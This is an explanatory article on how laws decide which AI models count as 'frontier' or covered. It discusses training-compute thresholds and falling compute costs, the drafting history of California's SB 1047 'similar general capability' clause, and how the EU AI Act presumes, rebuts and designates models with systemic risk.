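# Defining covered AI models by general capability: legal tests, benchmark gaming and user preference

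## What is a coverage test, and why do laws count training compute?

A coverage test is the part of a law that sets out which models or developers the law's duties apply to. Laws on advanced AI need one because legislators want duties such as publishing a risk framework or reporting a serious incident to apply to a handful of very powerful models, not the thousands of ordinary ones. These few are usually called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, though each law that uses the term defines it differently. Three US states and the European Union now have such statutes, as Maldonado noted in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), and all of them start from the amount of arithmetic used to train the model.

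*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier duties on whatever lies above it. US banking law gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets because size is a rough guide to the damage a failure would do. Product-safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which is a direct measure of the harmful substance. Computation isn't harmful in itself, so a compute threshold resembles the bank rule, though it takes more steps of inference to get from compute to harm.

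### From arithmetic to risk

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform while training a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate measure, given in FLOP per second.

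The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union sets its at 10^25. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, that a training run achieves 20% to 60% of that in practice, and that a frontier run lasts about 100 days. At 40%, one chip contributes roughly 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP over the run, so reaching 10^26 takes about 29,000 chips. With servers and networking, that hardware would cost about $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion.

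*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a series of correlations that link training compute to danger. As developers add compute and data, a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, regular enough that researchers call the pattern a "scaling law" and companies can forecast the error from those inputs. Models with lower error tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are evidence of capability, meaning what the model can do. Capability in turn affects risk, the likelihood and size of harm, since a model that can help a competent chemist may also help a malicious one.

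None of these links is exact, and Caputo notes that models sometimes show abilities nobody predicted. The last link is probably the weakest. Pistillo and colleagues point to biological design tools, which need little compute but could help someone create a dangerous pathogen. Compute also doesn't measure how widely people use a model after release, which Bommasani and colleagues count among its main defects.

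### Why compute is attractive all the same

Compute is useful to someone drafting a statute because it is one number, on the same scale whatever the hardware. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, whereas benchmark results do not exist until there is a model to test. This timing matters because some duties apply during training. A duty to guard a model against theft during that period does little good if the developer learns only afterwards that the duty applied.

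Compute use also appears in records outside the developer's own, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. It is hard to game, because a developer who wants to stay under the threshold must ordinarily train with less compute and accept a weaker model. Large training runs cost so much that a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

The lack of an industry standard for counting training compute makes it harder to audit. Published estimates usually count only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Pistillo and colleagues also cite the worry that a developer could avoid a compute threshold by training several models below it and combining their outputs.

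Outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was public, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not confidently rule out another 22. Inferring compute from performance is somewhat circular when the law uses compute to infer performance. But a regulator with access to the developer's records would not need to do this, so the problem is more an argument for reporting duties than against compute thresholds.

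### How the same capability gets cheaper

The more serious problem is that the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. Researchers find better training methods and prepare better data, so later developers can match an earlier model with less compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Ho (2026) guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

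Other estimates range widely above and below this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10, with a range from 2 to 400, but calls its method "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, suggests a factor of 60. It looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. That is close to the question a coverage test raises, though the figure depends on subjective weights.

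Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is exactly at the legal threshold today. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, an equally capable model will need 10^26 / g^3 FLOP three years later.

| Yearly factor (g) | Where the factor comes from | FLOP needed three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | low end of Ho's range | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2.83 | earlier estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 4.4 × 10^24 |
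| 10 | Ho's best guess | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 50 | high end of Ho's range | 8.0 × 10^20 |

By Ho's best guess, the job that took 29,000 chips for 100 days now takes about 29 chips. The exact figure deserves little trust, but even at a factor of 2, the later model uses an eighth of the compute and falls well below a 10^26 threshold. Lawyers call a test under-inclusive when it misses things the law was meant to cover, and this is the clearest example.

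The slower rates, in the upper rows of the table, may be closer to the truth for small developers. Companies rarely publish their compute, benchmarks stop being useful before anyone can measure a long trend with them, and Ho concedes that, if a critic's correction is right, one of Ho's own published growth rates could be as much as nine times too fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM network. By Ho's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the gain grows with the size of the training run, a firm with a small budget benefits less from the same invention than a firm with a large one. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale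 of real models.

Distillation achieves the same end more directly. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability without the expense of the original run. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from, using 3% of the training compute. Part of the yearly gain in the table probably comes from distillation and synthetic data, so multiplying that gain by the saving from distillation would count some of it twice. If the large model's compute does not count towards the small one's total, a near-copy of a covered model can escape the law.

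Training compute also misses much of the computation that reasoning models do, because it happens after training. Such a model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or makes many attempts and picks one, and none of this adds to training compute. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute to answer. None of the three threshold regimes he surveys imposes any obligation based on the compute a model uses to answer.

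Some evidence that the effect is large comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a digest of the organisation's findings: on some benchmarks reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer had been, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. Paying for compute with every answer is a real cost, and it might seem to limit the problem to rich users. But the price of reaching any given capability this way also falls quickly, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*

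### Too many models above the line

A fixed threshold can also fail by covering too much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in one year is about 1/125 the size of the largest run three years later. As training runs grow, more models cross a fixed threshold, including ones far smaller than the largest.

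In May 2025, Epoch AI published a forecast of how many models would exceed various training compute thresholds. Its researchers projected the largest training run of each future year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. They then assumed that other models would spread out below the largest in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, projected how many models developers would release, and counted those above each threshold. The first model over 10^26 FLOP had appeared only that February. The median projection was about 10 such models by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was still relying on the forecast in August 2026.

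The projected count for 2030 ranges from 61, if investment levels off, to 528, if it booms and spreads across many companies. These figures include only "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used or otherwise important, and all variants built on one training run count as one model. A regulator who had to register each variant would have a longer list.

Whether covering the extra models is a mistake depends on what the law is for. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025, because methods will have improved. If the danger begins at some absolute level of ability, a legislator who worried about the 2025 model has reason to worry about all 200. If the duties are meant for the few models that can do things no earlier model could, the test is over-inclusive, because it was not meant to cover most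 of the 200. Maldonado takes this second view and calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. The investor David Sacks made a similar complaint in October 2026 about a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The view that danger begins at an absolute level seems at least as defensible while nobody has good protection against the harms. It weakens as defences improve, and Pistillo and colleagues accept better defences as a reason to raise a threshold.

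### What could replace the count

Changing the threshold can't fix both faults, because fixing one makes the other worse. Raising it to 10^27 would shorten the list, though Epoch AI still expects more than 100 models above that level by 2030, and it would miss more of the efficient models than a 10^26 threshold already does. Lowering it would catch more of those models but lengthen the list. Some researchers have proposed counting "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. That requires agreement on how fast methods improve, and over three years the two ends of Ho's range give answers that differ by a factor of more than 15,000.

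Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it works best as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve closer review. That review needs its own standard, one more directly tied to the law's purpose. Any such standard is much less convenient than compute because nobody can apply it until the model, or at least an early version, exists.

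One candidate is a set of scores on named benchmarks. The law, or an agency under it, lists the tests and the scores that bring a model within its scope. Another is general capability, meaning how well a model does across many kinds of task compared with a reference model that the law identifies. The first draft of California's SB 1047, in 2024, took this approach, using the phrase "similar general capability". The last is user preference, measured by people's choices between competing models' answers rather than by tasks an examiner sets.

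## What did "similar general capability" mean in California's SB 1047?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024 to make developers of the most powerful AI models guard against catastrophic misuse. A developer of a covered model would have had to protect it from theft, keep the ability to shut it down, and test it for "hazardous capabilities", such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2024), the penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. Developers therefore had good reason to find out early whether the bill applied to them.

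LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill. Only the early versions covered models by capability, and the phrase "similar general capability" was in the coverage test for about six weeks.

| Version (2024) | Models covered |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance on benchmarks, or similar general capability despite a low score on one benchmark |
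| 20 March | Over 10^26 FLOP, or enough compute to expect performance similar to or greater than that of a 2024 model over 10^26 FLOP |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing cost |
| 3 September (final) | The same until 2027, when an agency would set the compute figure; also models made by extensive further training of a covered model |

### The February draft

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered a model if it met any one of three criteria, which lawyers call the limbs of a test.

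The compute limb covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, even if the model turned out weak. The benchmark limb covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. This second limb was meant to address falling compute requirements, since a developer who got the same performance from a tenth of the compute would still be covered. Industry best practices and standard-setting organisations were to determine what counted as similar.

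The general-capability limb covered a model that fell "below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability". Suppose a model matches the best systems at coding, chemistry and reasoning but does badly on a well-known mathematics test, perhaps because its developer had no interest in mathematics and left it out of the training data, or because the developer wanted a low score to escape the law. If a model had to reach the threshold on every benchmark to be covered, that one low score would take it out of scope. The general-capability limb was probably there to prevent this, though a determined developer could still try to lower many scores at once.

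The drafting was loose. The bill set no benchmark scores, so "the relevant threshold" had nothing to refer to. The phrase most naturally means the score that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would get. The limb also left out what the model had to be similar to, so readers had to infer it from the previous paragraph. The bill did not define "general capability" either. Read literally, "similar" even excluded a model trained with little compute that was far better than the reference models, though it is hard to imagine a court accepting that argument.

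### "Similar or greater performance"

The amendments of 20 March replaced the benchmark and general-capability tests with a single test. It covered a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Performance was to be assessed using the benchmarks commonly used to measure the "general performance" of state-of-the-art foundation models. Adding "or greater" brought in models that performed better, which "similar", read literally, would have left out. "General" now described the performance that the benchmarks measure rather than the model's capability, and the amendments removed the explicit rule about a low score on one benchmark.

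This version based the capability test on compute. A developer would ask whether the planned amount of compute, used with current methods, should produce a model as good as the reference class. This is close to the "effective compute" that some researchers have proposed, and its advantage was that a developer could attempt an answer before training, when several of the bill's duties began. It is less clear how the wording applied to a small model that owed its performance to distillation from a larger one. Its own training compute might be "sufficiently large" only because another developer had already used much more.

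Wiener's explanation of the compute threshold, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced, gives some support to an overall standard. He argued that a model's average performance follows predictably from training compute, while its performance on any individual task is harder to predict. The largest models at the time had probably used only about 10^25 FLOP. Tests of those models had shown warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to require testing once developers exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

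The phrase "in 2024" caused confusion because it appeared in both the compute test and the comparison test. In the compute test, it could mean that the 10^26 threshold applied only to models trained during 2024, so a much larger model trained in 2025 would be covered only if it met the comparison test. A footnote in the committee's analysis says that this was a drafting mistake, that the phrase was meant to come out in earlier amendments, and that Wiener had agreed to remove it. The California Legislature's text of 8 April removed it from the compute test but kept it in the comparison test.

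Keeping the 2024 date meant that the standard for comparison would stay permanently at that year's level, so more and more models would reach it as training methods improved. Without the date, the standard would have risen each year along with those methods.

It remained unclear which 2024 model was meant. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote several long commentaries on the bill, thought the drafters' intention was plain but wanted better wording. He read the test as referring to what a competent, state-of-the-art run of 10^26 FLOP would have achieved in 2024. On that reading, a developer who wasted 10^26 FLOP on a poor model would not have lowered the standard for everyone else. The test would also apply even if nobody trained a model with that much compute in 2024, and it was uncertain whether anyone would. He suggested that the drafters state this explicitly and clarify whether the comparison should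 also extend to the strongest model of that year.

He also wanted a date within the year, such as 31 December. The choice of month could have shifted the standard by almost as much as a tenfold change in the compute threshold. Ho's best guess is that compute requirements fall tenfold a year, and at that rate a run of 10^26 FLOP in December 2024 would have matched one of nearly 10^27 FLOP in January 2024.

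### A way out for weaker models

The bill also used comparisons to exempt models. Under the February text, a developer could be exempted from the main safety duties for a planned model by making a "positive safety determination" about it. One way to do this was to show that the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than one that already had such a determination.

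This fit poorly with the general-capability limb. A model with a low score on one benchmark could still be covered, but low scores on all of them could exempt it, whatever it could do elsewhere. Mowshowitz objected to treating lower scores as proof of safety and thought there were at least four obvious ways for this to fail. Some are easy to think of. A developer could avoid training on the subjects that the benchmarks test. The older model's scores might be inflated, so a more capable new model without inflated scores could score lower. The developer also had to forecast the scores, because the model did not exist yet.

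By 8 April the Legislature had added a second condition: the new model must also not have "greater general capability" than the one it was compared with. General capability had been dropped from the coverage test in March, but it now helped determine who could be exempt. The California Legislature's text of 16 April turned the determination into a "limited duty exemption" and let developers follow the safety rules without first considering whether a model qualified. The June version changed the wording to "equal or lesser general capability", which means the same thing. It still referred to benchmarks "relevant under" the definition of a covered model, although the same amendments had removed every benchmark from that definition.

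The exemption offset the fixed 2024 standard. More models would reach that standard every year, but once one developer had shown that a model was safe, others could rely on that finding for models that were no more capable. The burden would then fall mainly on developers at the frontier, even though the definition covered many more. If nobody could show that a model at a given level was safe, which Mowshowitz accepted was possible, he thought the duties should apply to everyone at that level.

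The exemption was removed in June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis (2024) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, which called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to assess the model before training it but had to train it in order to assess it. This overstates the problem, since the exemption was optional by then and a developer could train under the ordinary precautions and claim the exemption afterwards on the basis of tests. The committee's own reason was that the bill assumed models above a certain amount of compute were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. At least one writer sympathetic to the bill regretted the change, arguing that it made compliance more costly without making anyone safer.

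### The argument over the clause

Much of the public dispute was about which models a capability test would cover. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2024) warned that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", that is, models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can freely download and modify. He pointed out that the bill applied to any model with the required performance, however little it had cost to train, and so to startups as well as large companies.

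Mowshowitz replied that no open model then came close to that level of performance. He thought that at most three existing models might qualify under the February draft: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and perhaps Anthropic's Claude. He added that if some open models looked as good because their developers had gamed the benchmarks, defenders of those models could point out that users preferred the others. The next companies likely to be affected were Meta and Mistral, which were not small startups. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024) that only the company that trained the large original model had to test it, and that other developers could then modify it without further tests.

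These replies were right about 2024, and "outlaw" greatly exaggerated a duty to test a model and take precautions. But Ball was right about how the rule would work over time. By Ho's best guess, matching a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 would take about 10^24 FLOP two years later. On the assumptions behind Epoch AI's forecast, that would take about 290 chips running for 100 days, which a well-funded startup could afford. At the low end of Ho's range, where the compute required only halves each year, it would still take about 7,000 chips, and the startup would probably have to wait longer.

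Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, similarly objected that the definition was too broad and might penalise well-meaning developers of beneficial projects. Mowshowitz did not think a developer's intentions should matter. He denied that the definition would be too broad in the next few years, though he allowed that this could later become a reasonable concern. He argued that if models in the 10^25 range eventually matched the reference class, their smaller training runs would not make them less capable. That argument suits a law covering models above a fixed level of ability, but not one covering only the most capable models of the day, and the bill did not make it entirely clear which it was meant to be.

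Howard's worry would have been stronger if success on a single benchmark could make a model covered, because a narrow system that excelled at one task might then have faced the same duties as a general one. Mowshowitz agreed that such a rule would be too broad, but he read "general performance" as calling for an overall assessment. The bill's text supports his reading, though it gave no method for combining the scores. Two experts could therefore weigh the same ten results differently and disagree in good faith about whether the models were similar.

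Neil Chilson, a technology policy expert, thought the clause anticompetitive. He argued that a small model that performed as well as a large one should have been cheaper to bring into compliance, and that the clause removed this advantage to protect the big companies. Mowshowitz replied that the bill aimed to make capable models safe and used compute only as the best available approximation of capability. If so, it would be odd to exempt an equally capable model because it was cheap to train. He accepted that regulation can protect established firms, but expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what compute cost.

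That expectation was reasonable for the companies he had in mind. Alexander estimated that safety testing would probably add less than 1% to the cost of a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to train. That figure doesn't apply to the firms Chilson was worried about. If testing costs $1 million, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $200 million training run but doubles the cost of a $1 million one. The capability clause was the part of the bill that could cover developers with such small training budgets. So Chilson had a point about costs, though there is no good evidence that anyone wrote the clause to protect large companies.

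The trade group Chamber of Progress made a different complaint about competition. In its *New state agency would be required to certify AI models*, policy director Todd O'Boyle criticised the bill for "its incentives for new companies not to outperform old models". This incentive came from the exemption, because a new company could easily qualify only if its model stayed below the capability of an existing safe model. Some such incentive is hard to avoid in any law that puts heavier duties on more capable models, including one that counts compute.

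It was also unclear which benchmarks counted. A coalition of industry associations, led by the Chamber of Commerce, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. They expected its thresholds to be obsolete within a year, and thought that it equated size with risk and so imposed costs on responsible developers of high-performing models while missing small malicious ones. The committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would determine the commonly used benchmarks. The February text had mentioned best practices and standard-setting organisations, but the March version dropped them and named no replacement. Wiener promised to work on clarifying the definition.

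Alexander thought leaving the benchmarks unnamed was probably the only workable approach, because "it's too easy to fake any given benchmark". Companies already compared their models on a range of tests. A developer in doubt could ask the officials the bill would put in charge of guidance, and if a case came to trial, a judge would decide.

Many statutes leave a general standard for officials and courts to interpret, and this is a respectable way to draft a law. But it assumes that officials have been given the job of interpreting the standard. The new Frontier Model Division was to issue guidance on preventing risks from covered models, but the committee's summary of its duties does not mention choosing the benchmarks that determined whether a model was covered. Naming an agency to publish and revise a set of benchmarks would have answered the committee's question without giving developers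 one fixed test to aim at.

### From "or" to "and"

On 5 June, the California Legislature amended the bill to remove the capability comparison and add a price condition to the compute test. A covered model now had to be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and that much cloud computing had to cost more than $100 million at market prices.

Adding a condition to a law with "or" can only widen its coverage, while adding one with "and" can only narrow it. The March text would cover an efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP if its expected performance matched the reference class, but the June text would not. If training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP cost $90 million, the March text would cover it based on compute alone, but the June text would exclude it because it cost too little. Better methods therefore brought more models into scope each year under the March text, whereas falling compute prices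 would take models out of scope under the June text.

The size of the second effect depends on the price of compute. A model was covered only if its training compute exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and the amount that $100 million would buy. In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) considered these roughly the same, since a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million. A few months earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had roughly calculated the cost at $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips. At $70 million, the real threshold was already about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It would double each time the price halved, and rise slightly more when the $100 million figure was adjusted for inflation from 2026.

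MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributes the change to a fear that the bill would eventually cover smaller models of similar general capability, even ones that did worse on any given benchmark. That description fits the February wording better than the March wording, but the fear was well founded under either. After the change, the campaign for the bill could give startups a much simpler answer on its website, where *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the requirements applied only to models costing more than $100 million.

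Mowshowitz said that the amendment severely weakened the bill. Other supporters were less troubled. One had earlier proposed a plain threshold of 10^26 FLOP with no comparison clause, and did not think the new cost condition was crucial either. This supporter reasoned that the first dangerous model would probably be very expensive, and that governments would have had time to respond by the time one could be trained for $100 million. The argument fails if dangerous models arrive very soon or a sudden discovery makes them cheap, but the supporter thought both cases were somewhat unlikely and would require an emergency response anyway. Another reader thought the bill was only mildly weakened because dangerous capabilities should appear first in frontier models, but conceded that a cheaper model might also have them in the long run.

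This case for a plain number seems strong for a law that will last a few years and is meant to catch each new danger when it first appears. It is much weaker for a law meant to keep track of a dangerous capability after it becomes cheap, as the comparison clause was. Mowshowitz himself doubted that the amendment would matter much, partly because a developer below the frontier could have used the exemption anyway. Less than two weeks later, the Assembly committee proposed abolishing the exemption.

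That committee also worried that a fixed threshold could go out of date, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause a catastrophe and models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Its solution remained in the California Legislature's final text. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to revise the compute threshold every year, in light of scientific literature and other developments. It would also revise a separate threshold for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Until then, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would make it a new covered model.

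The agency had no power to add a capability test or change the $100 million floor, and the floor would have made its power to lower the compute threshold useless. At mid-2024 prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $10 million, so a model trained with that much compute would have stayed outside the law even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25. As long as prices kept falling, only raising the threshold could have changed which newly trained models were covered. The Assembly committee saw part of this problem and noted that the Legislature itself might have to lower the cost floor if cheap models became dangerous.

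The bill still referred to similar capability in one minor provision. When deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how its safety plan compared with those of developers of "comparably powerful models". The bill did not define this phrase either, but the comparison was only one factor among several and could not bring a model within the law. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate agreed to the final version 30 to 9, according to the legislative record that Plural (2024) reproduces. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so no agency or court had to apply any version of the definition.

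## Which laws and bills use capability to decide coverage now?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and the European Union has its AI Act. Of these, only the AI Act makes a model's capability the legal test. The three state laws rely on training compute, as does the FRONTIER Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in July 2026.

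The difference matters most for an efficient, highly capable model below the compute threshold and for a mediocre one above it.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Highly capable model below it | Mediocre model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Covered, though the Commission may have to find and designate it | Covered unless the developer rebuts a presumption |
| New York's RAISE Act before March 2026 | Similar to California's | Covered if distilled | Covered unless its compute cost too little |
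| California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315, New York's amended RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Covered unless an official raises the threshold for everyone |

### The European test

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers, the companies that put the models on the EU market, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

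Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. The words "or exceed" avoid a problem in SB 1047's first draft, which, read literally, left out models far better than the reference class. But "match" is stricter than the draft's "similar". A model slightly behind every leading system matches none of them, so coverage depends a good deal on how many models count as the most advanced.

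The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, unless someone shows otherwise. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that crossing this threshold is enough for the Act to cover a model but isn't necessary, so a model below it can still meet the definition.

In practice, the Act relies more on compute than its wording suggests. A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that its model meets the test or will meet it. But under the Commission's guidelines on the Act (European Commission, 2025), only compute can trigger this duty until the Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that matches the leading ones. On the Act's wording, the model has high-impact capabilities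 and the heavier duties apply at once. Yet the company has no official method for checking whether its model meets the test, and it need not notify anyone, so the Commission would have to discover the model itself.

The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The process can therefore start before the model exists, which is the main practical advantage of a compute threshold over a pure capability test.

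### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can contest the presumption in its notification by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk because of some special characteristic. For the first argument, the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises providers to include any other information that bears on capability, such as the model's size, its training data and the tools it will use.

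The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so a provider should have an easier case if its model is just over the threshold than if it is at five times the threshold.

The Commission doesn't count safety measures when deciding whether a model is covered. If a provider argues that its filters stop the model from giving dangerous advice, the Commission answers that the risk is still there and the filters are part of managing it. That seems right for a coverage test, because otherwise a developer could use its safeguards as grounds for avoiding supervision of them.

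The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a rebuttal. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first show the provider a draft decision and hear the provider's reply. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider receives the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The model is compared with the leading models at the time of notification, and the Commission says it has no fixed level of capability in mind. Rebuttal should therefore get easier each year for a model of a given size. In early 2024, when the largest models had used about 10^25 FLOP, a provider could hardly have denied that a competent model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was among the most advanced. Developers have since passed 10^26, so the same amount is now less than an eighth of what some leading models used, and the denial is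 much more plausible unless the provider's methods are unusually good.

Each provider has to make this case separately, however, which is an inefficient way to correct a threshold that has become too low for nearly everyone. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began on 2 August.

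### Designating a model

The Commission can also designate a particular model as belonging to the class. It can do so on its own initiative or after a non-binding "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in the main test. The criteria for this decision are in an annex to the Act, reproduced on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page. They include the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the size or quality of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a passing score, so the Commission has to make an overall judgement, on which two careful officials could disagree.

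Designation addresses the same problem as SB 1047's comparison clause, but only one model at a time and usually after some delay. A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. If a provider conceals a model above the compute threshold, its duties instead run from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission may fine it. After six months, a designated provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

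The delay is partly unavoidable. The Act's preamble (*Recital 111*, Mishcon de Reya) accepts that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. That could be too late for an efficient model with a dangerous ability, particularly if the developer has released the weights publicly.

It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model or accepted any rebuttal. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Even a complete list would not show why a model was missing, since the provider might have won a rebuttal or the Commission might not have noticed the model.

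Distillation is a partial exception to the need for designation. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one reason for this broad view. A company therefore probably can't avoid coverage by distilling its own covered model into a smaller one. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model ordinarily becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Distillation uses far less than that, so a rival's near-copy, trained on the model's outputs, could remain uncovered until the Commission designated it.

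### How the Commission might measure capability

Because the Act names no benchmarks, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned outside experts to suggest a method. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a three-step test. The proposal is the most concrete account so far of how the European definition could work, though it is not the Commission's position.

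In the first step, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, falls outside the class and needs no further testing. The second step applies similar cut-offs of 40% on a benchmark of very hard expert questions and 45% on the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark. Models that pass both steps take more expensive tests, including programming tasks. The regulator then combines all the scores into a weighted average and compares it with the score of a reference model it has chosen. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer the percentages only as illustrations.

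These screens reverse the rule in SB 1047's first draft, because one sufficiently low score rules out coverage. This saves money, but a developer could fall outside the class by neglecting mathematics, even if its model was excellent at everything else.

As a demonstration, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four benchmarks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. Nine models, including GPT-4o, reached its combined score of 0.99. A version of Mistral Large scored slightly lower, at 0.94, while the best model scored 3.1. The small gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o probably doesn't reflect a real difference in risk, but any threshold, including one based on compute, will produce some cases like this.

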